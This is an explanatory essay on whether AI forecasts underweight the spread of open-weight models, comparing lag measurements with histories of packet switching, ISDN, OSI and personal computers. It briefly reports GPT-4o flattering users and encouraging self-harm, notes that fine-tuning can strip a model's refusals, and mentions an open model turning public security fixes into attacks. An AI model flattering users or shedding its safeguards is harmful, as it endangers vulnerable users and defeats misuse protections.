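# Do AI forecasts underweight diffusion through open ecosystems?

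## What the question asks

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, what their use will change, and how likely they are to cause harm. Most well-known forecasts focus on a few leading laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell access to their best models but don't release the models themselves. Critics say these forecasts give too little weight to models that anyone can download and to the people who adapt them.

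Andrew Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, objects that popular scenarios barely mention open models. Steven Sinofsky (2025), in *DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)*, argues from the history of computing that large central systems tend to lose out to smaller and more numerous ones. Defenders of the forecasts answer that the leading laboratories reach each new capability first, and that being first is what matters. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, puts the laboratories' lead at about six months and thinks that is enough time to warn of a danger and prepare for it.

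### Weights, and what people can do with them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its examples. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The result is a long list of weights that costs almost nothing to copy. One version of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights.

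An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, either in a chat application or through an interface for other software. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

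The two kinds of release differ mainly in who controls the model afterwards. The table draws on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the second paper jointly.

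| | Paying user of a closed service | Holder of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | On the developer's terms, for as long as the service lasts | On owned or rented machines, offline if need be, with private data kept on site |
| Changing the model | Only through whatever fine-tuning service the developer sells | Any change at all |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer's filters stay on | The user can switch them off |
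| Oversight | The developer can watch for misuse and close accounts | Nobody has a central view |
| Copies | None to pass on | Anyone can share the original or an altered version |
| Faults found later | The developer can patch or withdraw the model | Existing copies stay in use |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row with two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops casual users but does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

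People who have a model's weights may not be able to use them well. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models still take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so misuse of them is mostly limited to well-resourced groups. This restriction loosens over time. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, a result included in *Open-weight models*, its running list of measurements. A capability can therefore reach people who can rent a server some months before it reaches people with a good desktop computer.

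People adapt and spread models mainly by fine-tuning them, merging them with other models or compressing them. The result of any of these is called a derivative model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. It can fit a general model to legal drafting or a minority language, and it can also remove the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens that tendency by accident.

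Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. It can spread capabilities quickly, even from a closed model whose weights are never released. Bengio and colleagues cite work that produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. They also note that distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because the teacher has to exist already.

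A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can search the web, run code, check the result and try again. Outsiders can build scaffolds around closed models too, but with an open-weight model they can change the weights along with the scaffold, and nobody can cut off their access partway through their work. The open ecosystem consists of open-weight models, the people who adapt them, and the tools, datasets and services built around them.

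### Capability, impact and risk

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users. How much it matters to a forecast depends on what the forecast is about. Suppose a closed model first reaches some capability at date *t*, and open-weight models reach it after a lag *L*, at *t* + *L*.

A capability forecast concerns the best system in existence by some date, so as long as closed models lead, it concerns *t* alone. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the closed model GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released three days earlier, scored about 152. If nobody had ever released an open-weight model, the top score that month would very probably have been the same. Open releases may have some indirect influence, since they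 let more researchers experiment and the leading laboratories can read what those researchers publish. But a forecaster predicting the top score in 2027 could reasonably have ignored Kimi.

Impact forecasts predict how the use of AI will change things such as prices, jobs, and the way a hospital or a software firm works. These effects can depend heavily on who has access to systems somewhat behind the best. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two open-weight models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. If they are right, a forecast of what businesses will pay for AI help with programming could be badly wrong if it extrapolates from the prices of closed services, even if it describes the frontier accurately. But critics of such forecasts also have reason for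 caution, because a model can do well on benchmarks without being widely used. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese open-weight model that made headlines in January 2025, matched a leading OpenAI model on a number of benchmarks, yet according to Cloutier and colleagues, no one used it for economically valuable work.

Risk forecasts estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Tse and colleagues break the estimate into four parts: what the model can do, who might misuse it, the setting in which it runs, and how well society can withstand the damage. Open release can greatly change who might misuse a model and the setting in which it runs, even if the model's abilities stay the same. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developer of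 a closed model with the same skill could filter such requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These measures and trained refusals are called safeguards. Where they work, the date that matters for misuse is closer to *t* + *L* than to *t*.

In such a case, a risk forecaster needs to know the uplift, meaning the increase in what a person can do with the model compared with the other tools available. A newly released model may add little if an earlier one already gives most of the same help. Bengio and colleagues add that such small increases can accumulate into a large one over successive releases.

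Diffusion does not dominate every risk estimate, though. Tse and colleagues list risks that open release makes worse, but they leave out loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. Dickson (2026) disagrees in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, arguing that however carefully a laboratory controls its own systems, other people will run comparable ones with few precautions or none. The case for counting open models is much less disputed for misuse by criminals or terrorists.

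### Omission, lag and consequences

A forecaster can underweight diffusion through open ecosystems by leaving out open models, by assuming they lag further behind closed models than they do, or by getting the lag right but misjudging its consequences. Evidence of one of these mistakes is not evidence of the others.

Omission is the easiest to detect, since it takes only a reading of the forecast and its supporting model. It is harder to tell whether the omission matters. A forecast of the top benchmark score loses little by leaving out open models. The test is to add an open-weight model to the forecast at a plausible date and see whether the conclusion changes. Dickson in effect runs this test on a long essay about AI risk by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which never mentions open models. Amodei's defences against misuse include trained refusals, filters that block dangerous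 answers, and keeping bad actors from getting access. All of these depend on the attacker not having the weights, so the omission affects the conclusion here. An author who doesn't mention open models may have considered them and judged them unimportant, in which case the dispute is about their consequences.

An assumed lag, whether stated as a number or only implied, can be checked against measurements. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months in data from May 2026. In October 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and a test of reasoning about furniture assembly gave about seven. By these figures, a forecaster who assumed two years was wrong, and one who assumed six months overestimated the lag for general ability but was roughly right for cyber capabilities.

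Such comparisons have limits. A laboratory may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, and a lag measured from public releases misses that period. Models with equal scores may also differ in usefulness, as the case of R1 suggests. Forecasters also need to estimate the future lag, which depends partly on whether companies keep releasing weights. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) raised the possibility that once models become good at cyberwarfare, developers such as Meta and DeepSeek will come under pressure to hold back releases. Forecasters can also give open models too much weight by assuming too short a lag.

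Misjudged consequences are the hardest error to demonstrate, and critics and defenders disagree about them a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, replied in the comments on Dickson's 2025 post and accepted that a minor laboratory might release the equivalent of a leading model about a year later. But AI 2027 describes an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems speed up AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Kokotajlo wrote that a year during such a period is "so long that it means irrelevance". He argued that governments and companies would by then have far stronger systems, which would find a terrorist's laboratory or limit the damage, though he said he was not confident of this. Dickson replied that a model that could threaten humanity in 2028 would not become harmless in 2029 because better ones existed.

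The two men could agree on every measurement of the lag and still disagree, because a lag affects different outcomes differently. Some outcomes depend on an absolute level of capability. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, more people can attempt it as soon as that model becomes available, however far ahead the frontier is, so the lag only postpones the problem. Other outcomes depend on relative position, as in a contest between two states or between an attacker's AI and a defender's, and there a modest lag might decide the result. The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index in early 2026, which would grow to about 40 if the frontier moved five times as fast and the lag in months stayed the same. Kokotajlo in effect argues that harms that depend on absolute capability turn into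 contests once the defenders are strong enough.

Evidence on this point has to come from what people do. Critics would have a stronger case if serious use or serious harm followed soon after open-weight models reached a given level of capability, even when better closed models were available. Defenders would have a stronger case if the holders of the better models made good use of their lead, for example by repairing vulnerable software before an open-weight model could exploit it. The pace of frontier progress also matters, because a forecaster who expects no intelligence explosion has much less reason to dismiss a lag of a few months.

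### Open release and general adoption

Much writing on AI uses "diffusion" in a broader sense, which causes confusion. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, for example, defines AI diffusion as the share of people who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* reports that this share was 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. The measure counts users of open and closed models alike, so if a company moved all its staff from a closed model to an open-weight one, the percentage would not change, even though control over the model would have passed from the developer to the company.

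The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also use "diffusion" in the broad sense. A review in Jotwell, a law journal, illustrates their scheme with legal work. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor object to AI forecasts because they think this last stage is a long way off, which would lead a forecaster to expect effects later than the progress of the models suggests. By contrast, the objection about open release is mostly that capabilities will reach more people, sooner and with fewer controls. Both could be right, because a hospital may take years to change how it works, while a criminal group with the weights and a few rented servers doesn't need a procurement department's approval.

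## Forecasts about networks and personal computers

In *DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)*, Sinofsky draws on the history of the computer industry, where he worked, to describe a cycle. Somebody invents a new way of computing, companies with a lot of money make it bigger and faster ("scale up"), and then cheaper and more numerous machines displace the big ones ("scale out"). Mainframes gave way to minicomputers, then microcomputers, then phones. He attributes this to customers expecting computing to get cheaper, so that when a technology consumes more and more capital, somebody finds a way around the expense. In January 2025 he thought the large American AI companies were deep into scaling up, and that if DeepSeek had not found a cheaper approach, some other outsider would have.

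Sinofsky's main example is AT&T, the American telephone company. He recalls meetings between Microsoft and AT&T about building an "information superhighway". AT&T's people considered internet technologies toys because they set up no fixed connection between the two ends and did not guarantee quality of service. AT&T wanted to enlarge the telephone network with more hardware, protocols and wires. In his account, Cisco, a young maker of network equipment, then added the missing features on top of the internet's own methods, with a small fraction of AT&T's money.

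Sinofsky has a stake in this argument. A reprint of the essay, *DeepSeek Was Inevitable* (2025), introduces him as an investor who used to run Microsoft's Office and Windows divisions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) lists him as a board partner on its page for Sinofsky and Casado's podcast *DeepSeek* (2025). A firm that funds startups gains if heavy spending does little to protect giant companies from newcomers. Sinofsky also concedes that DeepSeek confirmed what he already believed, and he says a few big companies might instead bundle AI into their products, as they once did with web browsers. His firmest prediction is that core technologies will become cheap or free, and he is less sure who will profit from them.

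### AT&T and packet switching

AT&T's resistance began about thirty years before the superhighway meetings, and the earlier dispute is better documented. In 1960, a telephone call kept a path through the network open for the whole call. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, a research institute working mostly for the US Air Force, wanted a network that could keep working after a nuclear attack. He proposed cutting every message into blocks of 1,024 bits and letting each block find its own way through a mesh of small switching computers with no centre. This is called packet switching, and the internet still uses it. Baran's simulations showed that a mesh with about three times the minimum number of links would keep almost all the surviving points in contact. The signals had to be digital because the quality of an analogue call became unacceptable after about five links, while a digital switch can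 rebuild a clean signal each time.

AT&T's headquarters told Paul Baran that his proposed network would not work. In *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990), Baran said that Jack Osterman of AT&T had summed up the company's position most honestly. Osterman said that the network couldn't possibly work and that, even if it could, AT&T would not help create a competitor. His forecast was wrong, but the refusal to help was a business decision, which a company can make without misjudging a network's prospects.

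AT&T had the knowledge to judge the idea. Baran told O'Neill that the digital engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had no trouble following him, but headquarters considered those engineers impractical. He also gave a reason a competent company might reject the plan. Every new piece of equipment had to work with all the old equipment, so AT&T could replace parts one for one but had no simple way to change the architecture.

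The Air Force offered AT&T money to build the network, but the company refused, according to Baran's 2001 interview with Wired. RAND's *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (1965) then urged the Air Force to develop it anyway, and an Air Force committee judged it feasible. But the job would have gone to a Pentagon communications agency that Baran thought incapable of it. In 1966 he persuaded his allies to drop the project because he feared that a botched attempt would discredit the idea for a decade.

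The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, which opened in 1969. Baran told Wired that ARPA wanted its researchers' terminals to reach more than one computer, and that surviving a nuclear war, the purpose popularly attributed to the ARPANET, was his own aim at RAND. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory had also independently invented packet switching in 1965. The innovation that AT&T dismissed therefore did come from outside the company, but from government-funded laboratories rather than small businesses.

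Outsiders make such mistakes too. Around 1950, Baran left one of the first commercial computer companies because he and his colleagues could not imagine selling more than a dozen machines. He told O'Neill the experience taught him never again to underestimate what technology could do with enough work.

### ISDN

The telephone companies' own plan for data was the Integrated Services Digital Network (ISDN), which would carry voice, computer data and still images in digital form over customers' existing copper wires. Engineers wrote about it often in the 1980s. Campbell (2025), in *Whatever Happened to ISDN?*, counts at least 15 papers on ISDN in Australia's telecommunications journal between 1984 and 1990, about 6% of everything it published in those years.

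In 1989 the American regional telephone companies projected how ISDN would grow. Harris and Enriquez later found that the companies had made the service available about as fast as projected, at least until 1992, but that customer adoption, measured by shipments of ISDN lines, grew much more slowly than projected. Hunter and Ellington (1992), two IBM employees, estimated in *ISDN* that worldwide acceptance was about 25% of earlier projections.

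ISDN was already selling poorly before the internet put an end to it, though Sinofsky's account encourages readers to blame the internet for its failure. Campbell connects ISDN's disappearance from the journal with the rise of the internet and of ADSL, a faster way of sending data over the same copper wires, but that came later in the 1990s. When Hunter and Ellington wrote, the internet's main American backbone was only beginning to carry commercial traffic, and few people outside universities had seen the web. They pointed to economic conditions. Michael Dertouzos of MIT, in a 1991 article that Elon University keeps in its collection of predictions, complained that ISDN existed in practice only in a limited, narrowband form. The telephone companies sold ADSL themselves and went on earning money from their wires.

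### OSI and TCP/IP

In the 1980s, the two main candidates for a common language between computers of different makes were TCP/IP and Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). TCP/IP was a pair of protocols that ARPA had sponsored and that the internet still uses. OSI was a much larger set of standards that international committees had been drafting since the late 1970s. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts that computer makers, telephone companies and governments on three continents backed OSI, and that by the middle of the decade its worldwide adoption seemed inevitable.

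The Defense Department and the National Bureau of Standards had adopted different transport protocols, and in 1983 they asked for an expert committee to resolve the difference. The National Research Council's *Executive Summary of the NRC Report on Transport Protocols* (1985) compared the Defense Department's protocol, TCP, with its OSI counterpart, TP-4. The committee found that the two did essentially the same job and that neither was intrinsically better. The whole ARPANET had been running on TCP since January 1983, while TP-4 had not yet run any large operational system. The committee nevertheless wrote that "the rest of the world is adopting TP-4". The Defense Department accepted a move towards OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers from August 1990.

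By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had beaten OSI, and an IEEE Spectrum article gives several reasons. OSI's committees let every interested party take part, and when computer and telephone engineers could not agree on a design, they included both designs, which made the standards larger and slower to finish. Equipment makers had to buy the OSI documents on paper, one copy at a time, but could implement TCP/IP for free. ARPA had also paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. Noel Chiappa, who lived through these events, adds in *OSI* (2013), a mailing-list reply to the article, that TCP/IP's head start in users mattered a great deal, because a network is more useful the more people it reaches.

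The 1985 committee knew of this head start and expected the Pentagon's commitment to TCP networks to grow by 50 to 100% within eighteen months. But it saw that growth mainly as a reason a later conversion to OSI would be expensive, and it considered the Pentagon a small part of the world market. It gave more weight to endorsements from governments and vendors than to the number of working systems.

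TCP/IP's victory is the most similar of these cases to the spread of open-weight models, because anyone could install a free, working product without asking permission. But it fits Sinofsky's pattern less well than he suggests. Many of OSI's designers were trying to weaken the control of IBM and the telephone monopolies, so an open coalition of challengers lost to a technology that the US government had subsidised for years.

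### The computer utility

In *The Computers of Tomorrow* (*The Atlantic*, May 1964), MIT professor Martin Greenberger expected "information utilities" to sell computing much as power companies sell electricity. Customers would use simple terminals to share large central machines over telephone lines. He thought a regulated monopoly might be best because the equipment and programs would cost so much. If private companies ran the business instead, one or two giants would probably dominate it. Douglas Parkhill developed the idea at book length in *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966).

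This made economic sense at the time. Many engineers relied on a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, which held that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. A buyer who spent twice as much would get four times the power, so each calculation would cost half as much. It was therefore cheaper for many people to share one big machine than to buy many small ones.

The microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, broke this rule. Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen writes in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that Intel developed the first one under contract for a Japanese calculator maker and then bought back the rights. Intel had no planned market and sold the chip to anyone who seemed able to use it. By the late 1970s small companies were building computers around such chips at prices a household could pay. Greenberger had wondered whether large companies would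 own private utilities, as some factories own generators, but he had not considered that individuals might have their own computers.

Greenberger did much better at predicting what people would do with computers. He described credit cards that a shop could check instantly, an automated stock exchange, insurance priced to the individual, shopping from a home terminal, and a trade in the resulting data. He thought that online computing might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. That was somewhat early, since about 42% of American households had internet access in 2000, while nearly 80% had a telephone in 1960.

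### IBM's personal computer

IBM, the leading mainframe maker, entered the microcomputer market in 1981. Christensen calls the entry well timed and uses it as an example of a large company that waited for a market to grow and still succeeded. IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and it published enough technical detail for other companies to make add-ons and, before long, complete copies.

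IBM seems to have underestimated sales of its personal computer. It is widely reported to have expected to sell about 240,000 in five years, and it passed that number well before then. The figure comes from people's recollections of the project, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast printed at the time.

Software from outside companies explains much of the demand for personal computers. In 1979 Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, which recalculated a table whenever the user changed a figure. Accountants and managers bought Apple II computers to run it. Lotus 1-2-3, also made by an outside company, created similar demand for IBM's personal computer from 1983. A forecaster who studied only the hardware in 1978 would have concluded, correctly on that year's evidence, that personal computers were hobbyists' devices with little business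 use.

Popular versions of this history rely on unreliable quotations. Ken Olsen, head of the minicomputer company Digital Equipment, supposedly said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home. Olsen later explained that he had meant a central computer running the household, controlling things like the lights and heating, and that he had no objection to people owning computers. His company came late to personal computers and did badly with them, but the remark is poor evidence of why. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly predicted in 1943 that the world would need about five computers, but nobody has found a record of this. A likely origin is a 1953 shareholders' meeting at which his son reported that IBM had expected five orders for one model from a sales trip and had received eighteen.

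### Forecasts of disk-drive sales

Anecdotes can't show how large forecasting errors usually were, or whether forecasts of outsiders' technologies were worse than other forecasts. Christensen's comparison of disk-drive forecasts comes closer. *Disk/Trend Report*, an annual survey to which every manufacturer sent its sales figures, also published forecasts for the next four years. Christensen compared its forecasts for five new types of drive with the number manufacturers shipped in the first four years.

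He sorted the drives into two classes. A sustaining technology improves a product in ways its existing customers already want. A disruptive technology is at first worse by those customers' standards but cheaper, smaller or simpler, so it finds new buyers. For example, smaller drives held less data than mainframe makers needed but fitted inside desktop computers.

| Drive | Christensen's class | Forecast error over four years |
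|---|---|---|
| 14-inch Winchester | Sustaining | 7% |
| 2.5-inch | Sustaining | 8% |
| 3.5-inch | Disruptive | 35% |
| 5.25-inch | Disruptive | 265% |
| 1.8-inch | Disruptive | 550% |

Christensen set each forecast at 100 and expressed shipments as a percentage of it. An overestimate can therefore be off by at most 100%, so the two largest errors must be underestimates. Taken literally, they mean that manufacturers shipped about 3.7 times as many 5.25-inch drives as forecast and 6.5 times as many 1.8-inch drives. The surveyors used interviews with leading customers and experts, trend analysis and economic modelling throughout. They underestimated the 1.8-inch drive most. It was the first to sell mainly outside the computer industry, and the customers they usually interviewed would have known little about demand there.

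The contrast rests on only five drives, which Christensen classified when he already knew how they had sold. Takahashi, Shintaku and Ohkawa (2013) examined the graph of drive performance that Christensen reused across several publications and found that its shape and vertical axis varied. They concluded that a technology can look disruptive or sustaining depending on the unit of measurement.

Forecasts for established products also went wrong more often than the table suggests. StorageNewsletter reported an industry forecast, made after the 1992 results were in, that total disk-drive shipments would reach 67.2 million in 1996. The actual number, according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD shipments exceed 100 million units/year*, was more than 100 million, at least 49% above the forecast. StorageNewsletter also reported that in the late 1990s Disk/Trend cut its estimate of the industry's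 revenue in 2000 from $74 billion to $39 billion in a single year, but barely changed its estimate of shipments. Disk/Trend knew the market very well, but prices had fallen faster than it expected.

### Forecasts that overshot

One objection to Sinofsky's history is that he picked the cases. People remember that AT&T dismissed the internet because the internet succeeded, but they don't tell stories about experts who dismissed strange proposals that came to nothing. A fair test would start from a list of all the forecasts that experts made about new technologies and count how often they were too low, but no such list exists for computing. The objection applies less to Christensen's five drives, because he included every new type for which he had Disk/Trend's forecasts, though all five were products that had reached the market.

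Some well-known forecasts were far too high. In the early 1980s companies predicted that by 1990 between 4 million and 25 million American households would subscribe to videotex, an early service for reading text and shopping on a home screen. About a million did. In the late 1990s telephone executives and a US Commerce Department report repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then at AT&T Labs, measured the traffic and found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by 8, while doubling every hundred days multiplies it by about 2,000. Companies that believed the higher figure laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed.

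Christensen describes another overestimate. In the early 1990s Hewlett-Packard built a 1.3-inch disk drive called Kittyhawk for handheld computers. Its managers studied the market, hired a research firm that confirmed their view, and worked closely with the companies designing the handhelds. They planned for $150 million of revenue within three years. The handhelds sold badly, and Kittyhawk sold a fraction of the forecast, mostly for unplanned uses such as Japanese word processors and small cash registers. Makers of video games then asked for very large numbers of a simpler version at about $50. Hewlett-Packard had designed a $250 product, had no money left to redesign it, and withdrew the drive in 1994.

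A defender of Sinofsky could reply that these overestimates support a weaker version of his claim, which is that forecasters can err in either direction because they have good information about a product but poor information about what strangers will do with it. The videotex, Kittyhawk and ISDN forecasters were all in this position. Elton, writing about broadband networks before most homes had them, argued that nobody could confidently predict whether demand for new services would be enough to pay for the networks. The evidence for this weaker claim is better than the evidence that experts consistently underestimate outsiders.

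### The return to central computing

Sinofsky's list of displacements runs from mainframes to phones, but a phone does much of its work by sending requests to a data centre. Since the 2000s companies have moved a lot of computing from their own machines to the cloud, where they rent processing and storage as needed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of that market, which is fairly close to the one or two giants Greenberger predicted in 1964. His forecast looked badly wrong in 1985 but roughly half right by 2015. Shared computing also contributed to the personal computer's success, since Frankston wrote much of VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that sold the machines, at night on one of MIT's time-shared computers.

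Defenders of laboratory-centred forecasts can argue that if computing alternates between centralised and decentralised forms, the shift from mainframes to personal computers does not show which way AI will go next. They can also point out that an AI service that millions of people reach through a browser looks a lot like an information utility.

Critics can also find an answer in the cloud. Sinofsky says nearly everything in it is built on open-source software such as Linux. A few companies own the machines, but anyone can use and change the programs that run on them. Similarly, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented servers depends on a large company for electricity and chips, but it can alter the model or move it to another provider. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI will stay in big data centres and still be wrong about who controls it and what it costs.

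### How AI models differ from personal computers

In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) makes the same comparison as Sinofsky but thinks it holds only in part. Ahn, who studies public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, expects more AI to run on personal devices, adapted to each user's data and habits, but expects the training of the most advanced models to stay centralised because it needs huge data sets and specialised data centres.

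Two people could write VisiCalc, but a team that small cannot train a leading AI model from scratch. The strongest open-weight models come from well-funded organisations such as Alibaba, and even DeepSeek, the outsider in Sinofsky's essay, grew out of a hedge fund. Individuals and small companies mostly adapt existing models, which somebody else paid to train, and build tools around them. On this view, the "edge" in AI cannot overtake the centre because it depends on the centre for those models.

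Personal computers also depended on a few suppliers, though. Hobbyists did not make microprocessors, which came from expensive factories owned by Intel and a few other companies. Apple, Bricklin and Frankston relied on those chips and still changed who used computers and for what. So outsiders can matter even when they depend on such suppliers.

The supplier's motives are a better reason for caution. Intel earned money on every chip it sold, so it wanted as many people as possible to build things with its chips. A company that publishes a model's weights earns nothing directly from a download. It may publish them to attract customers to its other services or to weaken a competitor, and it can stop when those reasons no longer apply. Outsiders might then wait a long time for better models. A forecaster in 1980 could safely assume that Intel would go on selling chips, but an AI forecaster has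 to allow for the possibility that open releases will stop.

Another difference between personal computers and open-weight models supports the critics' view. Manufacturers had to build and ship every personal computer, and households had to buy them, so even very successful machines took years to spread. An open-weight model can be on thousands of servers within days of its release. Past growth rates for hardware would therefore be a poor guide to how fast such a model can spread, although the organisations that use it may change as slowly as before.

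### What the record supports

The forecasters mainly misjudged how many people would want the cheaper or freer product, what they would use it for, and which companies would benefit. Except for Baran's network, which AT&T's headquarters thought could not work at all, none of these cases depended on outsiders building something more powerful than the centre had. IBM's personal computer was far weaker than its mainframes, and someone trying in 1978 to predict the fastest computer of 1985 could have ignored Apple. TCP and TP-4 did the same job. The 5.25-inch drive was slower and held less than the drives it eventually displaced.

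The history is therefore stronger evidence against forecasts of AI's impact than against forecasts of its capability. Forecasters who predict prices, profits or patterns of use from the plans of a few laboratories are in a position like that of the telephone companies in 1989, which knew what they were going to build. The comparison doesn't apply to forecasters who predict only how capable the best model of 2028 will be.

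The record also offers little evidence about timing over the two to five years that AI forecasts often cover. Baran did most of his work between 1960 and 1962, the ARPANET opened in 1969, and the internet became the standard network in the mid-1990s. IEEE Spectrum puts the American market for computer communications at $46 million in 1970 and $4.9 billion in 1988, which is growth of about 30% a year. An AT&T planner who left packet switching out of a five-year forecast of telephone revenue in 1965 would have been about right. The gap between closed and open-weight AI models is a matter of months, so neither side can settle the argument by pointing to a process that took three decades.

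For forecasts of use and price, widening the range of outcomes is easier to justify than shifting the forecast in one direction. Hewlett-Packard's managers drew a similar lesson from Kittyhawk. They told Christensen that their worst mistake was acting as though their market forecast was right. With another chance, they said, they would assume that nobody knew who the customers would be and keep enough money in reserve to change the product once they found out.

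## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best released closed models by two to ten months. The figure depends on what researchers tested, how they measured the lag, and whether developers could have seen the test questions beforehand. Most estimates of the lag in general ability fall between three and six months, while tests with secret questions tend to give longer lags.

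### How to measure a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. They choose a threshold score, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and calculate the time between their release dates. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model that reasons at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, and it reached higher scores on several benchmarks than any earlier model. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached some of the same scores on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later.

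Researchers can measure the lag at many thresholds on one benchmark, for example at every five percentage points, and a new open-weight model often crosses several at once. Suppose closed models reached 50% in January and 60% in June, and a new model raised the best open-weight score from 45% to 60% in September. The lag is eight months at 50% and three months at 60%. Averaging over all the thresholds therefore tends to give a longer lag than using only each model's top score.

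All of these lags are backward-looking. They measure the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model has caught up with. Forecasters need the forward-looking lag, which is the time open-weight models will take to catch up with today's best closed model. For o1-preview it turned out to be the same 4.3 months, but nobody could know that in September 2024. Estimates for recent closed models will be too low, because they include only those that open-weight models have already caught up with, and the longest waits are still going on. Forecasters therefore have to guess the forward-looking lag from the backward-looking one.

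Even for a single pair of models, the lag depends on which dates one uses. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model was already available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, and counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days. The weights' release date is more useful here because the model was closed until then.

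Some testers report the gap in points rather than months. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models in late April were 6 points below GPT-5.5, the leading closed model, on the testing firm's Intelligence Index. Converting that gap to months also requires knowing how quickly scores are rising.

### General ability

Epoch AI used its capabilities index for both of its estimates of the lag, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but measured the time differently in each. For the first, it plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. The exact result was 3.5 months, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months later, while in the summer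 of 2024 there was briefly no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not yet significantly better. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a generous rule, and the lag grew from four months to six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

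The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the first estimate, and the change of method could explain some of it.

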